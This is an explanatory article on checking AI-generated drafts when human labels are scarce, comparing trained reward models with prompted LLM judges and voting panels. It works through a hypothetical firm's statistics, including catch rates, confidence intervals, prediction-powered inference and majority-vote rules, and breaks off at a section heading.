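# Checking AI outputs when human labels are few: training a reward model or letting several models vote

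## The two ways to check AI outputs automatically

Organisations use AI systems to draft emails, write code and answer customers. The drafts arrive faster than staff can read them, and often nobody checks whether they are good enough to use. *A simple checklist for catching AI slop before it reaches your customers* (Dynamic Business, 2026) reports a YouGov survey of Australian workplaces in which 78% of senior decision-makers had seen output rise since adopting AI. More than a quarter of businesses said that AI-generated work goes to customers unchecked.

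Automatic checking gives most of that reading to a second AI system. The hard part is conveying to that system what "good enough" means, because an organisation usually has only tens, hundreds or perhaps a few thousand human decisions to go on. Explicit feedback from customers does not make up for this shortage, because it can be sparse and come from a small group of users, as Luo and Gao (2026) point out from their work at Meta in *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*.

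An organisation with few human labels has two main ways to check AI outputs automatically. It can train a model on its people's past decisions to predict what they would decide about a new output. Or it can give an existing general-purpose model a description of what is acceptable and ask whether the output meets it, often asking several models and combining their answers.

### An example firm and the basic terms

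A hypothetical firm uses AI to draft 50,000 customer replies a month. Its staff have read 400 drafts and recorded 360 approvals and 40 rejections. Reading a month's drafts at one minute each would take more than 830 hours, or about five full-time jobs. If the 400 are typical, one draft in ten, or 5,000 a month, is unfit to send.

Each of those 400 decisions is a *human label*, a recorded human decision about an AI output. For example, a supervisor reads a draft that promises a refund the firm does not give and marks it "reject". A label can also be a comparison, where the supervisor picks the better of two drafts answering the same complaint.

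A *checker* is any automatic system that decides whether an output is acceptable. One kind of trained checker is a *classifier*, which learns from labelled examples to sort outputs into fixed classes. The firm's classifier would take in a new draft and return "approve" or "reject". A *reward model* learns to give each output a score that predicts human preference. If staff would rather send one of two replies to an angry customer, that reply should get the higher score. The firm's labels are verdicts on single drafts, so a classifier is the more natural fit, but a reward model can do the same job once someone picks the score below which the firm holds a draft back. Developers usually build either one by *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on examples of one task. The firm might download a small language model that already handles English and continue its training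 on the 400 decisions.

A *judge* is a general language model that is prompted, rather than trained, to assess outputs. For example, the firm might send each draft to a commercial model and ask whether it can go out. The prompt contains a *written policy* that defines what counts as acceptable, such as "Reject any reply that promises a refund on an order more than 30 days old." A *panel* is several judges whose verdicts on the same output the firm combines into one. For example, if two out of three models vote to reject a draft, the firm holds it for a person to review.

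A checker, whether trained or prompted, can make two kinds of error. A *false approval* lets through an output that people would have rejected, such as a draft that promises a customer something the firm will not do. A *false rejection* stops an output that people would have approved, so an employee spends a minute on a draft that was fine. The two are worth counting separately, because software that approved all 50,000 drafts would be right about 90% of the time but would make 5,000 false approvals a month.

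### Learning a standard or reading it

More fundamentally, the two methods differ in how the standard gets into the checker. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (OpenAI, 2025), which announces a model that applies whatever policy a developer supplies, describes the usual way of building a safety classifier. Developers collect thousands of examples that people have labeled under some policy and train the classifier on them. The classifier never sees the policy, so it has to infer the rules from what the rejected items have in common and how they differ from the rest.

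With few labels, that inference is unreliable. Suppose the firm forbids staff to promise delivery dates. Its 40 rejections cover every reason a reply can be bad, so perhaps two or three involve a promised date, and those may also be long or unusually apologetic. The classifier can't determine from the data which feature mattered. A judge needs only one sentence stating the policy, because its general knowledge of English lets it recognize "you'll have it by Friday" as a promised date even though nobody at the firm labelled that phrase.

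In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter language model on 6,766 pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one. They compared it with DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model that they only prompted. On RewardBench, a general test of picking the better of two answers, the fine-tuned model was right 87.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 92.3%. On RM-Bench, a harder test with answers designed so that style misleads, the fine-tuned model scored 68.0% and DeepSeek-R1 88.1%. On the hardest portion of RM-Bench, the fine-tuned model scored 44.9%, which is worse than chance.

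This doesn't settle the matter, for two reasons. DeepSeek-R1 is a far bigger model, so part of the gap comes from size and general ability rather than prompting. Both benchmarks also tested the trained model on data unlike its training data, whereas a firm would train a model on its own drafts and use it on more of them.

A judge can miss errors, including those that depend on information the firm didn't write down. Luo and Gao, who work on AI agents that answer customers for many different businesses, stress that the same sentence can be correct for one merchant and made up for another. For example, a merchant's shipping terms determine whether a parcel will arrive in three days, and its written procedures determine whether the agent should ask for an order number before an email address. General knowledge can't answer either question, so their judges consult a shared store of facts about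 the business along with the rules.

The wording of the prompt also affects how well a judge performs. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 mark answers to factual questions under several versions of the same prompt. Its agreement with human annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.52 with no worked examples to 0.73 with examples and an instruction not to overthink. A judge depends on its policy roughly as a classifier depends on its labels, so a vague or incomplete policy will lead to vague or incomplete verdicts. In *LLJ Cards*, a set of documentation questions for people who use judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) want users to record how they chose their criteria, what those criteria miss and whose values they embed.

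A judge is also easier to update than a classifier when the standard changes. If the firm extends its refund window from 30 days to 60, some of its old labels now teach the wrong rule, and a classifier needs fresh labels and another round of training. With a judge, the firm can edit a sentence in the prompt instead. OpenAI treats this as a main advantage of supplying the policy at run time. Luo and Gao are more cautious. They regard the prompt as the executable form of the specification, so a changed guideline means a new release of the measuring system, and they want its error rates estimated again.

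The table sets out what each method takes for granted.

| | Trained reward model or classifier | Prompted judge or panel |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Enough to convey the standard by example, traditionally thousands, with plenty of rejections among them | None to start; some to find out how often the verdicts are right |
| Written rules | The model needs none, but the people who labelled must have applied a consistent standard | A policy clear enough to apply, plus the facts it depends on |
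| Volume of outputs | High volume suits it, since each check is fast and cheap | Moderate volume, or outputs that can wait; a panel multiplies the calls |
| Budget | Mostly up front, for labelling and training, and again when the standard changes | Mostly per output, with little to pay before the first verdict |

The invented firm's situation does not clearly favor either method. Its 400 labels, only 40 of them rejections, are little data for training. Its volume of 50,000 drafts a month is only a weak reason to choose a faster trained model. Xu and colleagues' trained model processed the 2,985 comparisons in RewardBench in 107 seconds, while the judge took 1,113 seconds to process them all. At those speeds, a month of the firm's drafts would take the trained model half an hour and the judge a little over five hours. The firm's texts and hardware would differ, but it has a whole month to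 check the drafts. The tenfold difference in speed matters far more in the setting Xu and colleagues had in mind, where a checker scores outputs continuously while another model is being trained.

### Where the two methods came from

Reward models began with tasks that people could judge but couldn't write a good scoring formula for, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips of a software agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. They trained a neural network, the reward model, to predict these choices by giving preferred clips higher scores, and then trained the agent to raise its predicted score. Teaching the agent a new behaviour took about an hour of human time.

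That history contains the best argument for learning from decisions. Staff can often tell that a reply will irritate a customer without being able to say why, and a policy can hold only what someone has put into words. But the small numbers are less reassuring than they look. The simulated robotics experiments used 700 human comparisons per task, not vastly more than the firm's 400 labels, but the true goal in those tasks was a simple function of distances, positions and speeds, while what makes a customer reply acceptable is much more complicated.

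In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI applied the method on a larger scale to a general language model, GPT-3. They hired 40 contractors to rank alternative outputs and trained a reward model on a dataset of 33,000 prompts. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The researchers used the reward model to train another model, but a firm could use one just to filter drafts.

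Prompted judges came from a different problem, ranking chatbots. Human evaluation was slow and expensive, so *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could replace it. The paper compared GPT-4's choices between two answers with about 3,000 votes from experts and 3,000 from the public. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

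The same researchers found faults in judges that still affect how people use them. Given two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time. When the researchers padded a list by repeating its items in other words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%, though they tested just 23 answers. Those models are long out of date, but the concern remains. Three years later, Chehbouni and colleagues attribute the spread of judges to their flexibility, scale and low cost, but still consider their validity and reliability open to question.

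In 2024, Verga and colleagues argued that a single large judge was expensive and tended to favour outputs from its own family of models. They replaced GPT-4 with a panel of three smaller models from three different companies and pooled the verdicts, an idea that goes back to the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with human annotators more closely than GPT-4 did, and it cost seven to eight times less at the prices of the time.

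Judges have become common, but they have not replaced human reviewers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on a survey and interviews of teams that run AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks. Of 31 deployed systems whose developers described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on human review and 52% used a judge. In *State of Agent Engineering*, a survey by LangChain, which sells tools for building agents, the corresponding figures were 59.8% and 53.3%. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team that used a judge also had people review the cases where the judge's confidence was low and a random sample of the others.

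Training was rarer in those interviews, where 14 of the 20 teams used off-the-shelf models with no fine-tuning. This finding is about the agents themselves, not the systems that check them, but one of the reasons the teams gave would also apply to a checker. They would have to repeat the fine-tuning whenever the underlying model was upgraded.

With enough labels, a trained reward model can still predict human choices better than a prompted judge. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (Chi, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) collected people's choices between pairs of AI-built web applications and tested how well each method predicted them. Random guessing would score 50%. Gemini 3 Flash, prompted as a judge, reached 69.1%. A fine-tuned reward model, which can also be cheaper to run, reached 70.8% on applications newer than any in its training data. It led by less than two percentage points after training on 20,160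 human comparisons, about fifty times as many labels as the invented firm has.

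## Counting the human decisions and setting aside a test set

The firm uses some of its 400 labels to fit the checker to what staff accept, either as training data or as examples for whoever writes a judge's prompt. It uses the rest, its *test set*, to measure how often the finished checker is right. The firm keeps the test set out of training and prompt-writing because a checker tested on the same labels used to build it will look more accurate than it is.

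Before dividing the labels, the firm needs to know how many it has of each class, how often people reject drafts overall, how often two people give the same verdict on the same draft, and why staff read these 400 drafts rather than others.

### The rarer class sets the limit

Staff rejected 40 of the 400 drafts, so the *base rate*, the share of outputs that people would reject, is about 10%. That makes accuracy a poor measure, since a checker that approved every draft would score 90%.

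Two rates are more useful. The *catch rate* is the share of bad drafts that the checker stops, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of good drafts that it stops. The firm can measure the catch rate only on the 40 drafts that people rejected. Adding more approvals to its 360 would not make that estimate more precise.

### How often two people agree

A checker can't match people's decisions any more closely than people match each other's. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), Nakamura, Tan and Yean each classified 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, following the same written instructions. On average, two of them agreed on between 53% and 99% of the texts, depending on the study. They had no training and didn't discuss hard cases, so an experienced team would probably agree more often.

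Raw agreement has the same weakness as accuracy when one class is rare. Suppose two supervisors at the firm read the same 100 drafts and each rejects 10. If they chose their rejections at random, they would still agree on about 82 drafts, nearly all of them approvals. If they agree on 90, they have only five rejections in common. Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure, corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Here the supervisors disagree on 10 drafts, and chance would produce about 18 disagreements, so alpha is about 1 − 10/18, or 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In each of four studies where fewer than 14% of labels were positive, Nakamura and colleagues found raw agreement above 85% but alpha below 0.45.

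This affects what counts as a good catch rate. In the example, the second supervisor caught only half of the drafts that the first one rejected. A checker that caught 75% of them would be a better stand-in for the first supervisor than the second supervisor is.

Low agreement often comes from faulty instructions, which the firm can fix. For one of the 14 studies, the researchers rewrote the instructions with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, and alpha among the three of them rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent language models also agreed with people more under the new instructions, although two small, older ones did worse.

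The same experiments showed that most of the models' disagreements with people were on texts that people also disagreed about. In the more reliable tasks, the models' average agreement with one person was about 0.89 when the other two people agreed and 0.66 when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that a mismatch with a human label shouldn't automatically count as the model's error. That is reasonable in political science, where nobody has the authority to say what a speech really meant, but a manager at a firm has the authority to decide the right answer for a disputed draft and can add the ruling to the written policy.

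### Why staff read these drafts and not others

Forty rejections in 400 drafts support a conclusion about the other 49,600 only if the 400 resemble them. Drafts in a log of human decisions often don't resemble the rest, because people record a decision when something has already gone wrong. Suppose the firm had kept only the drafts that employees escalated to a supervisor, and the supervisor had rejected 160 of 400. Applying that 40% to the whole month would give 20,000 bad drafts when the real number might be 5,000. The firm would also misjudge its catch rate, because employees escalate drafts that look odd, so the log would contain few of the smooth, confident replies whose mistakes nobody noticed.

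This is the *selective labels* problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) describes it with bail decisions, where a court finds out whether a defendant will return for trial only if it releases that defendant. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D’Amour, 2025) gives an example from a company that made small loans. The repayment record showed who was right when the AI would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, but there was no such record when the AI would have granted a loan that an officer had refused. Without further assumptions, the company's log gave only upper and lower bounds on the AI's performance, and those bounds widened as the number of cases without a record rose. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other fields with the problem, including content moderation on social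 media, which is close to what the firm is doing.

Statistical corrections are of limited help. If the firm knew everything that led employees to escalate a draft, it could give more weight to the kinds of draft they rarely escalated. But *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that this adjustment is impossible when some of the reasons went unrecorded, as employees' hunches usually do. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections often fail even when every reason was recorded. For example, if nobody ever escalates a short reply, the log contains no short replies to give more weight to.

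The remedy is to read a small random sample. Nakamura and colleagues recommend starting with one anyway, because it also shows how often the written rules give a clear answer. The example firm drew its 400 drafts at random from a month's output, so its 10% figure applies to ordinary drafts. Escalated cases are still useful for training and for writing the policy, but they don't belong in a test set meant to represent ordinary drafts.

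A firm can deliberately read a larger share of the suspicious drafts, as long as it sets and records the probability of reading each draft. If it reads one in ten of the drafts that a simple filter flags and one in a hundred of the rest, each unflagged draft it reads counts ten times as much in its estimates as each flagged one.

### What 200 test labels can show

Suppose the firm holds out 200 labels, with 20 rejections and 180 approvals among them, and tries a checker on those drafts. The checker stops 15 of the 20 bad drafts and 9 of the 180 good ones. Its catch rate is 75% and its false rejection rate is 5%. Its accuracy is 93%, just three points better than approving everything. The difference is easier to see in a month's work:

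| | 5,000 drafts staff would reject | 45,000 drafts staff would approve |
|---|---|---|
| Checker holds the draft | 3,750 caught | 2,250 false rejections |
| Checker sends the draft | 1,250 missed | 42,750 sent correctly |

Staff would read the 6,000 held drafts in 100 hours, whereas reading every draft would take more than 830. More than a third of the held drafts would be fine, because there are nine times as many good drafts as bad ones and 5% of the good ones would be held by mistake. Customers would still receive 1,250 bad replies.

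These counts look more precise than they are, because the 75% depends on only 20 drafts. A 95% *confidence interval* gives a range of plausible true rates, using a method that would capture the true rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions. One good method for small samples is the Wilson interval. It keeps every possible catch rate *p* that satisfies:

|0.75 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 20)

The right-hand side is how far the measured rate would plausibly stray from *p* by chance in a sample of 20. The values of *p* that meet this condition run from about 53% to 89%. With 5,000 bad drafts a month, the checker could be missing between 560 and 2,350 of them. The false rejection rate is based on 180 drafts, so its interval is narrower, from 2.7% to 9.2%. The base rate is also uncertain, since 40 rejections in 400 give an interval of 7.4% to 13.3%, or between 3,700 and 6,700 bad drafts a month.

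The more familiar textbook formula puts the measured 0.75 in place of *p* under the square root. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested this formula on 80,000 simulated test sets of 3 to 100 items with known true rates. Even with 100 items, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails at the extremes. If the checker caught all 20 bad drafts, the textbook interval would run from 100% to 100%, leaving no room for uncertainty, while Wilson's would run from 84% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's method or a simple Bayesian one, both of which take a few lines of code.

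Both simple methods assume that the drafts are independent. If five of the 20 rejections came from one customer's long complaint, a checker might catch all five or miss all five, depending on whether it handled that complaint correctly. The real uncertainty would then be larger than the formula gives. Taking one draft per conversation avoids this.

If a check of *n* cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. This is called the *rule of three*. It works because, with an error rate of *e*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* × *e* is about 3. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives the rule for samples larger than 30 and warns against concluding that a treatment is harmless because no harms were observed.

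For example, if a manager reads 100 drafts that the checker approved and finds nothing wrong, up to 3% of approved drafts could still be bad, which is about 1,300 of the 44,000 that go out each month. The checker in the table lets through 1,250 bad drafts a month, and a manager who read 100 of its approved drafts would still find no bad ones about one time in 18.

### Stretching the labels with a judge's verdicts

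Human labels are scarce, but a judge can produce a verdict on every draft. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two to estimate an average, such as the share of drafts that are unfit to send. The judge first assesses a large number of unlabelled drafts. The firm then uses its labelled drafts to find out how far the judge's average is off, and corrects for it:

estimate = judge's rejection rate on the unlabelled drafts + (people's rejection rate − judge's rejection rate, both on the labelled drafts)

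Suppose the checker in the table is a judge that rejects 12% of the month's drafts. On the 200 test drafts, the judge rejected 24 (12%) and people rejected 20 (10%). Subtracting this difference of two percentage points from the judge's rate for the month gives an estimate that people would reject 10% of the month's drafts. The correction removes the judge's bias, whether it rejects too many drafts or too few. If the judge's verdicts closely match people's, the correction varies little from sample to sample, and the estimate is more precise than one from the 200 human labels alone.

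Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) showed in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that, when unlabelled outputs are plentiful, this can make an estimate at most as precise as one based on 1/(1 − ρ²) times as many human labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. They proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same yes-or-no verdicts, unless it also models how the verdicts depend on the content of each output.

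Their main theorem limits that correlation. It assumes that the judge agrees with people at least half the time, but no more often than the system under evaluation produces acceptable outputs. At the firm, where 90% of drafts are acceptable, the judge would have to agree with staff on 50% to 90% of drafts. Under those conditions ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels, however many drafts it reads. Intuitively, the correction requires measuring how often the judge is wrong, and if its mistakes are at least as common as bad drafts, that takes about as many labels as counting the bad drafts directly.

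A stronger judge can raise the limit. If it makes only ε times as many mistakes as the evaluated system, the limit becomes 2/ε, so a judge with half as many mistakes could make each label worth up to four. The firm's judge is wrong on 7% of drafts and the drafting system on 10%, so ε is 0.7 and the limit is about 2.9. The actual gain is smaller, because putting the judge's error rates into the formula gives a ρ² of 0.42, which makes the 200 labels worth about 340.

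Gains in the experiments were also usually below the ceiling. Dorner and colleagues used GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges on a multiple-choice knowledge test, and the gain exceeded two only when they evaluated Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. These models are now old, but the theorem concerns the gap between the judge and the system it evaluates, so it still holds when both improve. A firm that drafts with a cheap model and checks with an expensive one has the best chance of a large gain.

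A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee any gain from using a judge. The firm's staff approve 90% of drafts, so software that approves everything agrees with them 90% of the time, but its verdicts add no information. A judge's catch rate still has to be measured on drafts that people rejected, because its own verdicts can't establish it.

### Testing whether a judge can stand in for a person

A firm may also want to know whether a judge is as good as another employee. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a procedure for this that needs at least three people to label the same items. For the firm it would work as follows:

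1. Set one person's labels aside. On each draft, compare how well that person and the judge agree with the remaining people.
2. Work out the share of drafts on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, which reflects the judge's lower cost. The suggested allowance is 0.2 when the people are experts, 0.15 when they are skilled workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.
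4. Repeat this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

Calderon and colleagues found that 50 to 100 items are usually enough, although the stricter allowance of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150. They tried six models on ten datasets, and the results depended heavily on the task. When the models had only instructions, at least five of the six passed on each of three datasets, two of which involved restaurant reviews. None passed when comparing chatbot conversations or rating summaries. Adding four worked examples to the prompt helped nearly every model.

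The firm's low rejection rate would cause trouble here too. In one part of the summary data, people gave the top score 89% of the time. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* acknowledges that a judge giving everything the top score would pass, because it would tie with people on most items. Similarly, a judge that approved every draft could pass at the firm. The proposed fix weights each item by how rare its majority label is, so a rejection would count nine times as much as an approval. But with those weights, by the paper's formula, 100 drafts with 10 rejections would be only as informative as 36 drafts split evenly between approvals and rejections.

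The original test also needs the same people to label every item, which is awkward for a firm whose staff work in shifts. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Each item needs three human labels, which can come from anyone. The test replaces one of them with the judge's label and measures whether agreement within the group falls, repeating this on many random resamples of the data. By default, the judge passes if the test can rule out a rise in disagreement of more than 10%.

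Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets, though not every model on every dataset. With a standard prompt, the judge passed in 71 of the 201 combinations of model and dataset, and with the best of several prompts it passed in 95. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. No model passed on one dataset about loneliness, even though people's agreement was high, at 0.90. One image dataset had known correct answers, so they could check the test against them. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

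About 100 items were often enough for this test as well, but tasks with only two classes, like the firm's, need more. The researchers advise against using the test when agreement among people is below 0.2, because a judge that answers at random can pass when agreement is very low.

For the firm, three people reading the same 100 drafts would take five hours in total. That would be worth doing if the alternative to the judge is hiring another reviewer. But passing means only that the judge is about as good as one more person from the same group. If the supervisors miss half of each other's rejections, a judge could pass and still let through more bad drafts than the firm can tolerate. The catch rate and the monthly counts are a better guide to how many bad drafts get through.

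### Splitting the 400 labels

The checker can't learn from rejections in the test set. The table shows the trade-off, assuming the checker catches exactly 75% of the bad test drafts each time.

| Labels held out for testing | Rejections among them | 95% interval for the catch rate | Rejections left to learn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 8 | 41% to 93% | 32 |
| 200 | 20 | 53% to 89% | 20 |
| 320 | 32 | 58% to 87% | 8 |
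| 400 | 40 | 60% to 86% | 0 |

With 80 test labels, the firm couldn't tell a checker that misses most bad drafts from one that catches nearly all of them. Increasing the test set to 200 labels narrows the interval a great deal, but going on to 320 helps much less. An even split is therefore a sensible default if the firm hasn't decided which kind of checker to build.

A firm that has settled on a judge can hold out more, perhaps 320. The judge gets its standard from the written policy, so the remaining eight rejections and 72 approvals are enough to try out the wording and supply a few examples. Training is harder with so few decisions. A common rule of thumb for ordinary regression is one predictor for every ten cases of the rarer class, so 20 rejections would support just two predictors. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already knows the language, so the rule doesn't apply directly,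 but it shows how little a model could learn from 20 rejections if it started from scratch.

With a trained model, the firm can also rotate the labels. It divides the 400 into five groups of 80, trains on four groups and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every group. All 40 rejections then contribute to the measured catch rate. The result measures the training method rather than any one finished model, and the firm has to train five times. Rotation doesn't suit a judge whose prompt someone wrote after reading all 400 drafts.

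Whatever the sizes of the two parts, the firm should split the drafts at random within each class, so that both parts contain 10% rejections, and should keep drafts from the same conversation together. It should do this before anyone starts writing a prompt. If an employee rewords the policy after seeing the test results and tests again on the same drafts, the prompt is being fitted to those drafts, and the score will gradually become too optimistic. A second person should also read the test drafts to check their labels, since one wrong label among only 20 rejections shifts the catch rate by about five points.

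Both kinds of checker should be tested on the same drafts, but a test set with 20 rejected drafts is only big enough to show large differences between them. Suppose a panel catches 15 of the bad drafts and a trained classifier catches the same 15 plus three more. Even if the two were equally good, there would be a one-in-four chance that one of them caught all three of the drafts on which they differed.

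The easiest way to improve on this may be to read more drafts. At a minute each, another 600 random drafts would take ten hours and yield about 60 more rejections. If the firm added all 600 labels to its 200 test labels, a measured catch rate of 75% would have an interval of 65% to 83%, and the other 200 labels would still be available for training.

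## Setting up a panel of models that vote

A firm can run a panel before it has any human labels. It writes a policy, chooses the models that will act as judges, sets the format of their answers, collects a separate verdict from each and combines the verdicts. A few labels still help, because the firm can use them as examples in the prompt and to find where the policy's wording fails.

### From a written policy to separate verdicts

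OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy consisting of an instruction, definitions, criteria for what does and doesn't break the rules, and four to six short borderline examples. For example, the firm's rule might be "Reject any reply that promises a delivery date", with "You'll have it by Friday" as an example to reject and "Your parcel left our warehouse today" as one to approve. The guide advises against words like "usually", and suggests stating which rule takes priority when two conflict and sending unclear cases to a person. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) worked best. Putting several policies in one prompt somewhat reduced accuracy.

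Lail (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Practical LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques on RewardBench 2*, added a one-sentence criterion to a general grading prompt, such as an instruction to focus on whether the mathematical reasoning is valid. This raised accuracy by 3.0 percentage points at almost no extra cost.

If the firm holds out 320 labels for testing, the other 80 can supply the examples. It can put three borderline drafts of each kind into the prompt, run the judges on the remaining 74, and read every case where a judge disagrees with staff. Some disagreements will be mistakes by a judge. Others will come from a rule that staff apply but nobody wrote down, which the firm can add to the policy.

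The same wording may not suit every judge, so the firm should try each prompt on each judge. In tests by Verga and colleagues, the instruction not to overthink improved GPT-4's agreement with people, but it barely changed Claude 3 Haiku's and made GPT-3.5's much worse.

A sensible starting panel is three models from three different companies, excluding the company whose model writes the drafts. On one set of questions, Verga and colleagues found that each model scored its own answers more generously, relative to human scores, than any other judge did. An odd number of judges also prevents tied votes.

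The prompt should specify the exact form of the answer, such as "APPROVE" or "REJECT" followed by the number of the rule, so that software can read it. Some answers will still be unreadable. In *ROPOLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) found that this happened with 13 downloadable models an average of 0.6% of the time on one benchmark and 3.4% on another, but the smallest model failed on 33% of the items in a multilingual test. If the software records an unreadable answer as a zero, a formatting error counts as a harsh verdict. It is safer to ask the model again and, if that fails, to send the draft to a person.

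If the judges compare two answers instead of assessing one, the order of the answers can change the verdict. The usual remedy is to ask each judge twice, with the order swapped, and count it as undecided if the verdicts conflict. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead shuffle the options at random for each question, which takes fewer queries. This keeps the right answer from appearing more often in one position, but it doesn't show which verdicts depended on the order. The firm can skip this step because its judges assess one draft at a time.

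Finally, each judge should answer without seeing the other verdicts. Some systems have models debate before they vote, which may correct some errors. But Acharya and colleagues point out that debate makes the judges dependent on one another by design, which undermines the main mathematical argument for voting.

### Why independent votes help

That argument is the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes it as the first and simplest of a family of results about group decisions. It makes four assumptions:

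- There are two options, and one of them is right.
- Every voter has the same probability *p* of choosing the right one, and *p* is more than one half.
- The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake on a case doesn't make another voter's mistake on that case more likely.
- The majority decides.

Under these assumptions, a larger panel with an odd number of voters is more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as it grows. With three judges, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

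*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are right is 0.512 and the chance that exactly two are right is 0.384, so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five judges, the chances that five, four or three are right are 0.328, 0.410 and 0.205, which add up to 94.2%.

The theorem also implies that if *p* is below one half, a majority is wrong more often than a single judge. This can happen at the firm even with judges that look accurate, because the theorem applies separately to bad and good drafts. Suppose each judge stops 40% of bad drafts and 2% of good ones. Each judge is 92% accurate overall, but a majority of three would stop only 35% of the bad drafts. Before relying on a majority, the firm should check that each judge stops more than half of the drafts that people reject.

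### How many rejections should hold a draft

Besides using a majority vote, the firm can hold a draft when any one judge rejects it, when all of them do, or when at least *k* of *n* do. The table compares these rules for a month's 50,000 drafts. It assumes that each judge catches 75% of bad drafts and wrongly stops 5% of good ones, and that the judges' errors are independent.

| Rule for holding a draft | False approvals, out of 5,000 bad drafts | False rejections, out of 45,000 good drafts | Time to read held drafts |
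|---|---|---|---|
| A single judge rejects it | 1,250 | 2,250 | 100 hours |
| Any one of three rejects it | 78 | 6,418 | 189 hours |
| At least two of three reject it | 781 | 326 | 76 hours |
| All three reject it | 2,891 | 6 | 35 hours |

A majority vote of three judges makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single judge. Real models share some of their mistakes, so their majority would probably miss more than 781 bad drafts.

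Letting any one judge veto a draft catches nearly every bad draft, but staff would have to read 6,795 more drafts than under the majority rule to find 703 more bad ones. That is nearly ten minutes of reading for each additional bad draft. A draft that exactly one judge rejects is bad only about 10% of the time, no more often than a draft picked at random, because the two approvals cancel out the rejection. A veto makes sense if a bad reply could do serious harm, such as giving dangerous advice about a product, but not if the problem is just an awkward tone.

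A larger panel can hold back fewer good drafts without missing more bad ones. With five such judges, holding every draft that at least two reject would also miss 78 bad drafts, but it would hold only about 1,000 good ones instead of 6,418.

Judges can also give scores, which the firm averages. Verga and colleagues averaged ratings from 1 to 5 because three judges often gave three different ratings, which left no majority. The firm can then raise the cut-off for approval to get fewer false approvals, but it will get more false rejections.

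The drawback of averaging is that one extreme score can outweigh the other two. Suppose the firm holds drafts that average below 3. Scores of 4, 3 and 1 average 2.67, so the firm holds the draft even though two judges found it acceptable. This is useful if the third judge noticed a false promise, but it is a false rejection if that judge misread the policy. A judge that gives almost everything a 5 can have the opposite effect. Scores of 2, 2 and 5 average 3, so the firm sends the draft despite two poor marks.

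Using the median, or middle score, prevents both problems. The firm would send the draft scored 4, 3 and 1, because its median is 3, and hold the one scored 2, 2 and 5, because its median is 2. For approve-or-reject votes, the median is the same as the majority.

Acharya and colleagues recommend the *geometric median* for judges that score several qualities at once, such as accuracy and tone. It treats each judge's scores as a point in space and finds the location with the smallest total distance to all the points. In one test, they replaced 30% of the sets of scores from three judges with random extremes. The typical error was 1.45 points with the average and 1.18 with the geometric median, about 19% lower. Without corrupted scores, the geometric median's error was at most 6.4% higher than the average's. Few firms will see close to 30% of scores go wrong, so the usual benefit will be smaller,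 but the method costs almost nothing to run.

### Several models, or one model several times

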